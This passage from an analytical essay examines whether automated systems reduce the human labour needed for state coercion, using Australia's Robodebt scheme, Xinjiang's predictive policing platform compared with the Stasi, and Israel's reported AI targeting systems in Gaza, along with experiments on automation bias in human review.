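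Automation had removed almost all the work of calculating a debt, but staff still had to answer calls, review objections and collect money. The scheme cost A$971 million to set up, run and wind back, according to the royal commission's figures in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. It saved an estimated A$406 million or so, leaving a net loss of A$565 million. Robodebt may not have saved much labour overall, but it let the department pursue far more people than its officers could have investigated properly.

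### Debts, deaths and compensation

The average debt was about A$4,070. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people by deducting money from their benefits, taking their tax refunds and drawing on their bank accounts. Some accounts, including one in Eureka Street, give a figure of 526,000 people.

The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reported that Holmes had identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from the scheme. Beach wrote of many documented deaths connected to the debts. Ms C, a complainant in Glenn's report, had been studying and working part-time in the year under review. In January 2017 she wrote to the social services minister that hours on the phone to Centrelink had made her miss shifts, that she had lost her job through stress, and that she had been having suicidal thoughts. The department had demanded A$4,386.09 from her and eventually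 cut the debt to A$507.55.

In May 2020 the government said it would cancel debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The debts totalled A$1.751 billion, and the government refunded A$746 million to people who had already paid. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest, including legal costs.

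The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which Beach approved in June 2026. Up to A$475 million of this is for compensation, and about 116,000 people have registered. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, and the last payments are due by the end of July 2028.

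The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two settlements add up to roughly that amount, so most of it seems to be money the government had no right to.

### Why the scheme lasted four years

Frontline staff raised concerns about the scheme, and the royal commission later recommended that managers set up proper ways to review and respond to them. A 2022 Senate committee report, which Barnold Law (2022) reproduces, describes employees who were unable to override automated processes. Under the old system, officers checked payslips as part of their job, so stopping a false debt took no courage. Automation removed this routine check, which probably protected more people than open refusal by staff would have.

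In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. If the government had asked parliament to change the rules retrospectively for past recipients, it would probably have faced strong opposition.

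By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister to explain the income-averaging error. Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics. Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister, had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

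The Ombudsman investigated the same year. Social Services gave his office a new in-house opinion, which cited no legislation or case law, that averaging was lawful "as a last resort". When investigators pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 warning and falsely claimed that the department had since changed the plan to address it. Glenn criticised the letters, the website and the treatment of vulnerable people, but he accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) praised "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations. Human Services had persuaded the office to leave legality out of that review.

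Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected the debt of the person who had won but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which would have tested the point, but it did not. The tribunal did not publish decisions made at the lower level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them. One ruling prompted Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz, whose draft advice in August 2018 was that averaging was not permissible. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

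Several Australian bodies could have stopped Robodebt, but if one failed to, the others were more likely to fail too. The Ombudsman relied on the departments for legal advice, and the departments then relied on the Ombudsman to reassure everyone else. A small number of senior officials could weaken several checks at once by controlling a few documents.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials during the drafting of the 2015 proposal, and that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had found that Morrison allowed cabinet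 to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question. The anti-corruption commission did not refer anyone to prosecutors because key admissions from its investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

### What ended it

Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In March government lawyers told Human Services that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. The department recalculated it to zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on the method. But the lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, whose opinion was much harder to ignore. In September he advised that averaged tax data could not support a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

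On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. Shortly afterwards it settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration that averaged income alone was insufficient evidence of a debt. Unlike the tribunal's rulings, the declaration was public, and it undermined every debt based on averaging. A senior official's willingness to act also mattered. The royal commission credited Renée Leon, then head of Human Services, with taking the first steps to end the scheme.

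### Putting people back into the process

The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear way to seek review of them, and a body to audit the systems that make them. It also wanted agencies to make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Access to the rules may not be enough, since the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office examined Robodebt's rules in 2017 and concluded they reflected the law.

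Politicians have put more emphasis on staff. In the Department of Social Services' *3,000 Staffing Boost for Services Australia*, the government promised to prevent another Robodebt by "bringing human oversight back". It later set aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers, in response to unlawful benefit cancellations under a separate system that penalises jobseekers. Welfare advocates told The Point that more agency staff would make no difference to people whose payments had been suspended by outside contractors.

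The Dutch childcare benefits scandal gives some reason to share their doubts, because officials stayed involved and serious harm still followed. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay years of childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, software scored applications for risk, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Automation bias may have made the reviewers too suspicious of these families. But officials also followed a harsh rule, which the courts upheld for years. Under it, a family could lose its whole allowance over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Bill Shorten (2021), then an opposition politician, contrasted this with Australia,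 where no minister had lost a job over Robodebt. A legal duty of human oversight, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, would have done little by itself for the Dutch parents, since people were already reviewing their files and applying the rule that took away their allowances.

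## Predictive policing and surveillance in Xinjiang

Robodebt took money from people without anyone having to arrest them, but mass detention needs police, guards and buildings, so it is a harder test of whether software can replace people. Since late 2016 the Chinese government has detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, a north-western region where about 13 million of them live. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates of up to a million people in "political education" camps. Police found some of the detainees through a computer system that flags people as suspicious. In the same period, Xinjiang advertised more police jobs than ever before.

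### The Stasi's staff and informants

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is a useful baseline because people did nearly all of its work. One informant, code-named "Karsten Wolf", spent three weeks in January 1985 as a manager on a West German building site where East Germans were putting up flats. The Stasi's *Mündlicher Bericht des IMS "Karsten Wolf"* (1985) records his account of a bus that had room for only 17 of 22 arriving workers. Some drunken electricians took the train home again, and one of them, whom Wolf could not identify, asked which Russian was responsible.

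In 1989 the Stasi had about 189,000 such informants, or one for every 89 citizens, according to the archive's notes on that report. The BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files, counts 91,015 full-time staff in 1988. Staff and informants together made up about one in 60 of the population. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the 189,000 figure had replaced an earlier estimate of 174,000, and some historians think the newer figure is too high.

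Most informants worked for the Stasi out of political conviction, fewer for money, and fewer still because they were blackmailed. The Stasi therefore relied on a great deal of willing cooperation, but it still could not save the East German government in 1989.

### What the platform collects and flags

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is one of the main surveillance systems in Xinjiang. Police and other officials use it through a mobile app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. The researchers reconstructed the forms officials fill in and the tasks they receive, but without a password they learned much less about how the central system works.

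The platform combines data on a very large scale and links it to each person's national identity number. Some of the data comes from cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, and devices that pick up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. The platform also monitors electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials add details by hand, including a person's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car.

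The app flags many ordinary behaviors, such as using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than normal, or leaving one's home district without police permission. It lists 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and has officials look out for people who often avoid using their front door. It also flags some peaceful religious acts, such as donating to a mosque, but most of its criteria do not mention religion or ethnicity.

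Much of the system seems to consist of simple rules. For example, if someone other than the registered owner is driving a car, the system prompts an officer to investigate. Human Rights Watch could not tell how much the central system also uses more advanced analysis.

Even simple rules can produce lists that clerks would take far longer to compile from separate files. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports that the platform found 4,122 people who had opened and closed accounts at least three times with the same identity card. The Command's *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

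Officials then have to act on each flag. The app assigns them "investigative missions", which may require them to visit a home, question the family or search a phone. One official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from trying to keep up. The app also scores officials' performance and logs their location when they submit information. At Józefów some policemen avoided the shooting by slipping away, which is harder for an official whose work and location are recorded. The platform may therefore have reduced officials' chances to shirk even as it gave them more work.

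### One week in June 2017

The best figures on what happened to flagged people come from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), another of the leaked China Cables. Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the platform sent local authorities in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". By the end of that week, officials had sent almost two thirds of them to camps.

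| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Officials could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

In the English translation, the prefectures' totals for people flagged add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total, and the breakdown for preventive surveillance is also slightly off. The figures for the camps and for criminal detention, which matter most here, do add up.

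Officials probably spent little time on each case. *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) instructs them to check people one by one, send anyone they could not yet clear of suspicion to "concentrated training", and report back within three days. Officials did review cases, but doubt counted against the person under review. Robodebt also penalized people when officials had not established the facts, though with a bill rather than detention.

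Officials sent about 75% of the people flagged in Hotan to camps, 68% in Kashgar, 55% in Aksu and 28% in Kizilsu. The same platform produced all four lists, so local decisions probably still mattered a good deal. Kizilsu's list may also have contained more people whom the authorities considered a minor risk.

The Command complained that local staff checking the lists were neglecting hard cases, and told them to go into homes and question people. Some of the people on the lists had moved away or died, and others had used someone else's papers or an unregistered phone. Public officials and university students were "difficult to handle". The staff may have been reluctant, but they could equally have been overworked. Zhu Hailun, Xinjiang's top security official, responded by writing on the bulletin that police chiefs and party secretaries should intensify their examinations.

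Public officials and students had some protection because of their status. If the checks cleared an official, he could settle the matter with a written guarantee through his employer, and students were to receive "criticism and education". The bulletin contains no such arrangement for farmers or shopkeepers.

### The people Xinjiang hired

The main evidence on labour comes from job advertisements. *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, Zenz's (2018) written testimony to the US Congress, presents figures he collected with James Leibold. Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's party secretary in August 2016, and in his first 12 months the region advertised 100,680 security jobs, 13 times the annual average for 2009 to 2015. Nearly all were police jobs, and 86% were for assistant police, who need little education.

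Not every advertised post is filled, so to estimate the size of the force, Zenz and Leibold assumed that the police filled 75% of the posts advertised since 2008 and lost 3% of their staff each year. By this estimate, the force grew from about 21,000 in 2007 to about 113,000 in 2017. The 2017 figure is equivalent to 478 police for every 100,000 residents, compared with about 212 in China as a whole and 453 in East Germany in 1989. The estimate could be far off, since Xinjiang does not publish police numbers and even the starting figure is a guess based on national ones, but the error would have to be enormous for the force to have shrunk.

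Most of the recruits went to "convenience police stations", small posts that stand every 300 to 500 metres in dense city centres. In 2017 Zenz and Leibold wrote for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, that Xinjiang had about 7,500 of these stations and was recruiting around 12 assistants for each. That is about 90,000 people, close to the number of assistant police jobs advertised. The assistants staff checkpoints, search people's phones and patrol, often in 24-hour shifts.

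This weakens the idea that the platform caused the hiring. Chen had introduced the same kind of police station in Tibet in 2011, long before Xinjiang's platform, and he might have recruited most of these people anyway. But the platform did complement the police. Checkpoints supplied it with information, and some received its warnings in real time, so an assistant there could stop a particular person instead of relying on a hunch.

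Cameras also needed staff. By 2016, Urumqi, the regional capital, had more than 160,000 cameras and employed 1,000 people to monitor them round the clock. The cameras covered places that would mostly have gone unwatched otherwise, since no city would have hired 160,000 guards. Zenz and Leibold concluded that surveillance in Xinjiang still relied heavily on recruiting people, despite official boasts about digital policing. US immigration enforcement has also hired many more officers while linking more databases.

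The police were only part of the workforce. Human Rights Watch reports that since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit and monitor families. From October 2016, a related campaign called "Becoming Family" required officials to stay regularly in Muslims' homes. The visitors collected information for the platform. Groups of ten households also had security duties. *The architecture of repression* (Xu, Leibold and Impiombato, 2021) treats this arrangement as part of the party's grassroots control.

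The platform could help the state fill the camps faster, but people still had to run them. Zenz's *The Xinjiang Police Files* analyses leaked instructions that describe special police units with military assault weapons, and photographs in the files show guards handcuffing detainees. Nobody has published a reliable count of camp staff. If the camps held a million people and employed one person for every 20 detainees, a ratio chosen only for illustration, they would have needed 50,000 staff.

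A rough comparison with East Germany leaves it unclear whether technology reduced the number of people needed to police Xinjiang. The Stasi's staff and informants, together with the 73,000 regular police, came to about one person for every 48 inhabitants. Xinjiang's estimated police force and its 200,000 home visitors come to one for every 75 inhabitants, or one for every 42 of the 13 million Turkic Muslims who were the main targets. Both totals mix full-time and part-time work, and the Xinjiang total leaves out the paramilitary police, the secret service and the camps.

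The Xinjiang authorities also had to find people willing to do the work, and many of them came from the groups the authorities were targeting. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture, 83% of the new assistant police were Uyghurs, though these drives were not a representative sample. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, argue that the high pay drew less-educated applicants and that creating jobs was itself a way to keep order. Some recruits also hoped that a police job would protect them from persecution.

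It was harder to leave the police than to join. Several of Zenz's sources said that the authorities threatened to send minority officers to the camps if they tried to resign. An assistant policeman from Kizilsu, asking for help on a legal advice website, wrote that his superior had threatened him this way. In Sharp's theory, workers have power because they can withdraw their help. The authorities in Xinjiang needed more helpers than before, but they made quitting so dangerous that the helpers' numbers gave them little protection.

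### What the study of police AI adds

By contrast, Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition went on to hire fewer officers. Their study is much broader than the Xinjiang evidence. The economists matched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to 7,837 facial-recognition companies and identified 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. They compared these with 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported by the news media between 2014 and 2020.

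When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38, when the economists counted only the unrest that the weather predicted. Purchases of surveillance cameras also rose after unrest.

The purchases also helped the suppliers. In the two years after its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of nearly half. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. If these findings are right, one government's spending on repression can make the same tools better and easier to buy elsewhere.

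Police AI coincided with less hiring across China but a hiring boom in Xinjiang, probably because the aims differed. A police department that wants to keep protests at a tolerable level can use cameras to do the same job with fewer patrols. Xinjiang's leaders wanted to monitor everyone without gaps and then detain a large part of the population. This increased the amount of work much faster than the new tools increased what each officer could do.

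The study cannot test this explanation. Its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the security AI contracts in Xinjiang. It also doesn't measure how many people officials detained or how many guards they needed. It does measure unrest, but it relies on news reports to do so. The economists argue that Chinese censors generally tolerate reports of local protests, but that is much less plausible in Xinjiang, where the government tightly controls information about violence.

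Xinjiang is also too unusual for a national average to describe. The average prefecture in the study hired about 59 police a year. In Chen's first year, Xinjiang advertised nearly 98,000 police jobs, or about 7,000 for each of its 14 prefecture-level areas. That is more than a hundred times the average, though it counts advertised jobs rather than hires.

### Do errors limit control?

Some political scientists think the power of these systems is overrated. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that a ruler using any system to predict who is dangerous must choose between two kinds of error. A system that flags people readily catches innocent people and angers them, while a more selective one misses real opponents.

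False alarms are the biggest problem when opponents are rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is right 99% of the time. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct. Having people check every flag creates a backlog and loses much of the system's speed, but without those checks, innocent people are arrested because of its mistakes.

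Arithmetically, better AI could solve the problem of false alarms, although Anastasopoulos and Lian believe it cannot. A system that wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms in a population of one million, and an analyst could check those in a morning. Their other arguments are stronger. People who know what the system looks for can change their behaviour, so it keeps learning from out-of-date patterns. Local officials also distort the data by hiding or exaggerating trouble, depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance.

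Officials in Xinjiang had an incentive to detain people, because they had much more to fear from releasing the wrong person than from detaining an innocent one. Human Rights Watch found official documents with the slogan that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and officials themselves risked detention if they seemed disloyal.

The claim that false alarms restrain rulers does not fit Xinjiang well. It assumes that wrongful detentions harm the government by wasting effort or angering the public. Anastasopoulos and Lian's best example is the end of China's strict covid controls in December 2022, after restrictions on the whole population led to protests in several cities. In Xinjiang, the errors mainly affected a minority that lived among checkpoints and had no free press or independent courts. The government seems to have accepted a vast number of false alarms and built camps to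 hold the people flagged. Uyghurs would have been safer if the authorities had ignored most of the alerts or had lacked the police to act on them.

One detention could also lead police to other people without any prediction. *Preventative Policing as Community Detention in Northwest China* describes a Kazakh woman whom police detained in Urumqi in May 2017. They scanned her phone and found that she had been in contact with Gulbahar Jelilova, a Uyghur woman in Kazakhstan. Eager to please her interrogators, the detainee telephoned Jelilova, whom police later detained. The scan was quick, but interrogators still had to get the detainee to make the call.

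*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a case in which technology replaced people more directly. During the pandemic, people in China needed a green code on their phones to travel or enter many public places. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. Without the codes, the officials might have needed police to find and stop each depositor. Instead, a few people could change a database and rely on staff at stations and doorways to turn the depositors away. Those staff were still necessary, but they had no way of knowing that a red code was political, so they could hardly refuse to enforce it for that reason.

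### Language models in censorship and policing

Language models could reduce the labour of reviewing messages and case notes, which previously needed a person to read them. Evidence on how Chinese security agencies use these models is still fragmentary. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 pieces of text for a system that used a language model to find politically sensitive material, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Older censorship software relied heavily on lists of forbidden words, which people can avoid with a pun or an allusion, but a language model is more likely to catch the meaning. The leaked data did not show who had built the system or how many human censors it might replace.

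In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records and give warning of their movements. The request is good evidence that someone in or near the government wanted such a system, but it doesn't show that the system was built. Xinjiang's platform was already doing this kind of record-matching in 2017, and ChatGPT's role was limited to drafting the proposal.

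Chinese regulation keeps some people involved. Since March 2022, large platforms have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, later rules on synthetic media and generative AI added human review of politically sensitive functions, along with content controls that are one reason Chinese chatbots refuse many political questions. The reviewers' job is to protect the party from a model's mistakes. They help a citizen whom the model wrongly flags only if they also have a reason to clear him.

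### China's account of the campaign

The Chinese government presents its policy in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism and says its surveillance finds terrorists with precision. There have been real attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi. In a March 2019 White Paper, the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. It describes the camps as vocational training centres and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. Its embassy in London dismissed the China Cables as a fabrication.

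Zenz and Leibold accept that the number of known attacks fell. The security campaign may have contributed to the decline, but this does not show that detention on this scale was necessary. Human Rights Watch objects that Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism broadly enough to cover "abnormal" beards, and that much of what the platform flags has no clear connection to violence.

The bulletin from June 2017 is also hard to reconcile with a campaign of precise counter-terrorism. In one week, officials in four prefectures criminally detained 706 of the people the platform had flagged and sent 22 times as many to the camps for "education and training". The number sent to the camps that week was higher than the number of people the government says it arrested as terrorists across Xinjiang in about five years.

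## Israel's target-generating systems in Gaza

According to Israeli intelligence officers, the air force could bomb people in Gaza at home after software flagged them. This takes far fewer people than sending police to collect those flagged, as China had to do in Xinjiang. Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and abducted about 240 more. Israel responded by bombing and then invading Gaza. By the temporary ceasefire in late November, it had killed almost 15,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's authorities, and their count passed 70,000 two years later.

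Much of what is public about the Israeli army's targeting software comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) relied on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the software. The sources are anonymous, and the army disputes much of what they said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the army has put speed before accuracy, but also that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

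### What the three systems reportedly did

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. The army has acknowledged using it. Lavender marks people and, according to the officers, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members from surveillance data and looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. "Where's Daddy?" tracked people officers had selected and alerted the army when they entered their family homes.

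Before the war, the army reserved this kind of attack for senior militants. An officer had to check the evidence that a man was a senior commander, then find out where he lived and when he was at home. This was manageable for a few dozen names. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, the officers told the Guardian that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser had to approve it.

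After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target for assassination, whatever his rank. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who many of them were. Lavender took over most of the identification, and other software linked the members to addresses. "Where's Daddy?" took over much of the surveillance, but the air force still needed pilots and bombs to carry out the strikes.

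Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom +972 calls B., described this as a peak, because the number depended on the minimum score the army set for marking someone. He said officers lowered that minimum on days when they ran short of targets.

The reported error rate of about 10% has a similar weakness. According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved Lavender's lists for general use. A sample of 300 would be large enough to estimate the error rate to within three or four percentage points, but the estimate would apply only to the cut-off and the definition of a militant in use at the time. At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 who were not militants,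 and a lower cut-off would probably have raised that proportion.

Some errors came from the data. Lavender reportedly flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. One source said the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry whom he did not consider militants. This would have trained the software to associate some civilians' communication patterns with Hamas membership.

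### Fifty targets a year and a hundred a day

The best-known figures on target output come from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023. In an interview that year with the Israeli news site Ynet, he said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that it produced 100 a day once it activated its new "machine" during the May 2021 war. Over a full year, that would be a 730-fold increase.

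Kochavi's comparison is poor because it sets an earlier slow period against the middle of a war. The army had struck more than 100 targets a day in earlier wars, according to figures collected by +972 Magazine.

| War in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
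| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The software seems to have made more difference to how long the army could keep bombing. Intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value within weeks. In 2023 a senior officer told the Jerusalem Post that the army could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them. The army had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The bottleneck shifted from identifying targets to the supply of bombs. One officer said that the army soon stopped attacking junior militants in large numbers, mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

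None of this shows that the army needed fewer intelligence staff. Kochavi said that the targets division, set up in 2019, had hundreds of officers and soldiers. There is no count of how many people did the same work before, although there is one for the US military's Maven system. Without Lavender, the army would have had to identify tens of thousands of junior militants by hand or, more likely, would not have tried.

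A single officer could also do far more alone. One source said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision to have made without senior commanders. At Józefów, by contrast, Major Trapp needed hundreds of policemen to kill about 1,500 people, and each policeman had some chance to opt out.

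### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said the database was not a list of people the army had confirmed it could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. The army also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

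The Israeli army's denial that it uses predictive software is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. His slides, which +972 obtained, show that the system learns the features of known Hamas members and then rates other Palestinians. He said the army had used the system in 2021 and stressed that people made the final decisions.

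The two accounts of human review are easier to reconcile, because the army describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. Producing targets at that scale would have made any requirement to examine each one properly harder to meet.

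### What a reviewer can do in 20 seconds

The 20-second figure comes from B., who said he spent about that long on each person Lavender marked and dealt with dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to the target's voice, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value" beyond his stamp of approval. Other sources also said that the target's sex was the only check required for junior militants, although officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike might kill.

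Five people spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about a week, but they would need about three and a half years if they spent an hour on each. The army could have assigned more reviewers, but one intelligence officer defended the quick reviews by saying that junior militants did not justify the manpower.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. But commanders could have both accepted a 10% error rate and allowed 20-second reviews, and the officers said the first decision led to the second.

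Experiments on automation bias offer some evidence about how many errors a hurried reviewer would catch. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

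Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, they were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so in the harder rounds, which combined less time with a worse view. The experiment does not separate those two effects. Knowing a little about AI seemed to increase reliance on it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most.

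Changing an answer could be reasonable, because some of the advice was right. Participants averaged only 53% correct in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment therefore measures how much people rely on AI better than it measures whether they rely on it too much.

The later study compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It counts only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer. In rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer because of that advice 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, about 8% of cadets and 18%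 of the public followed it.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably misleading because, judging by the number of rounds analysed, it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the participant, who then had nothing to change. The difference in how the groups responded to wrong advice is more convincing, but it may not be due to military training. The cadets answered 77% correctly during practice, against 52% for the public, and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. However, the difference persisted when the researchers controlled for practice scores.

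Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied a civilian decision in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third were civil servants. In each experiment, participants made decisions about teachers' jobs using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, they were more likely to follow negative advice from either source if it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. The civil servants did not do this, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

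The experiments give little support to the idea that people accept whatever a computer tells them. In the aircraft studies, most people kept their answers when the AI was wrong. But they had formed a view before they saw its advice, and in the easier rounds they could check the advice against the picture. According to B., officers in Gaza started with Lavender's conclusion and did not have to look at the intelligence behind it. A reviewer who sees no evidence cannot correct a mistake, even if he has no automation bias.

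B. said a common error was to bomb a man's son or brother because he had borrowed the man's phone. Checking for a male voice would not reveal that, even if the check took 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures tell staff to trust software more than they should, senior officers are to blame for the result, not the bias of the staff who follow them.

Time pressure still matters. B. said that his superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets, which gave reviewers a strong reason to approve the next name. Lavender's apparent success also made approval easier. Officers began with fuller checks and dropped them as the software kept "getting it right". If nine approvals in ten are correct, a reviewer gets used to approving. This fits a review of earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that found more automation bias when a system was consistently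 accurate.

The software may also have made officers more willing to take part. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said the machine's coldness "made it easier". B. only had to listen to a few seconds of someone's voice, whereas Major Trapp's men had to face the people they shot.

### Speed, rules and review

The number of deaths depends on how many places the army bombs, how many bystanders it is willing to kill in each strike, and how often it picks the wrong person. The software mainly affected the number of places bombed. Commanders decided how many bystanders could be killed in each strike, and less thorough review made the army pick the wrong person more often.

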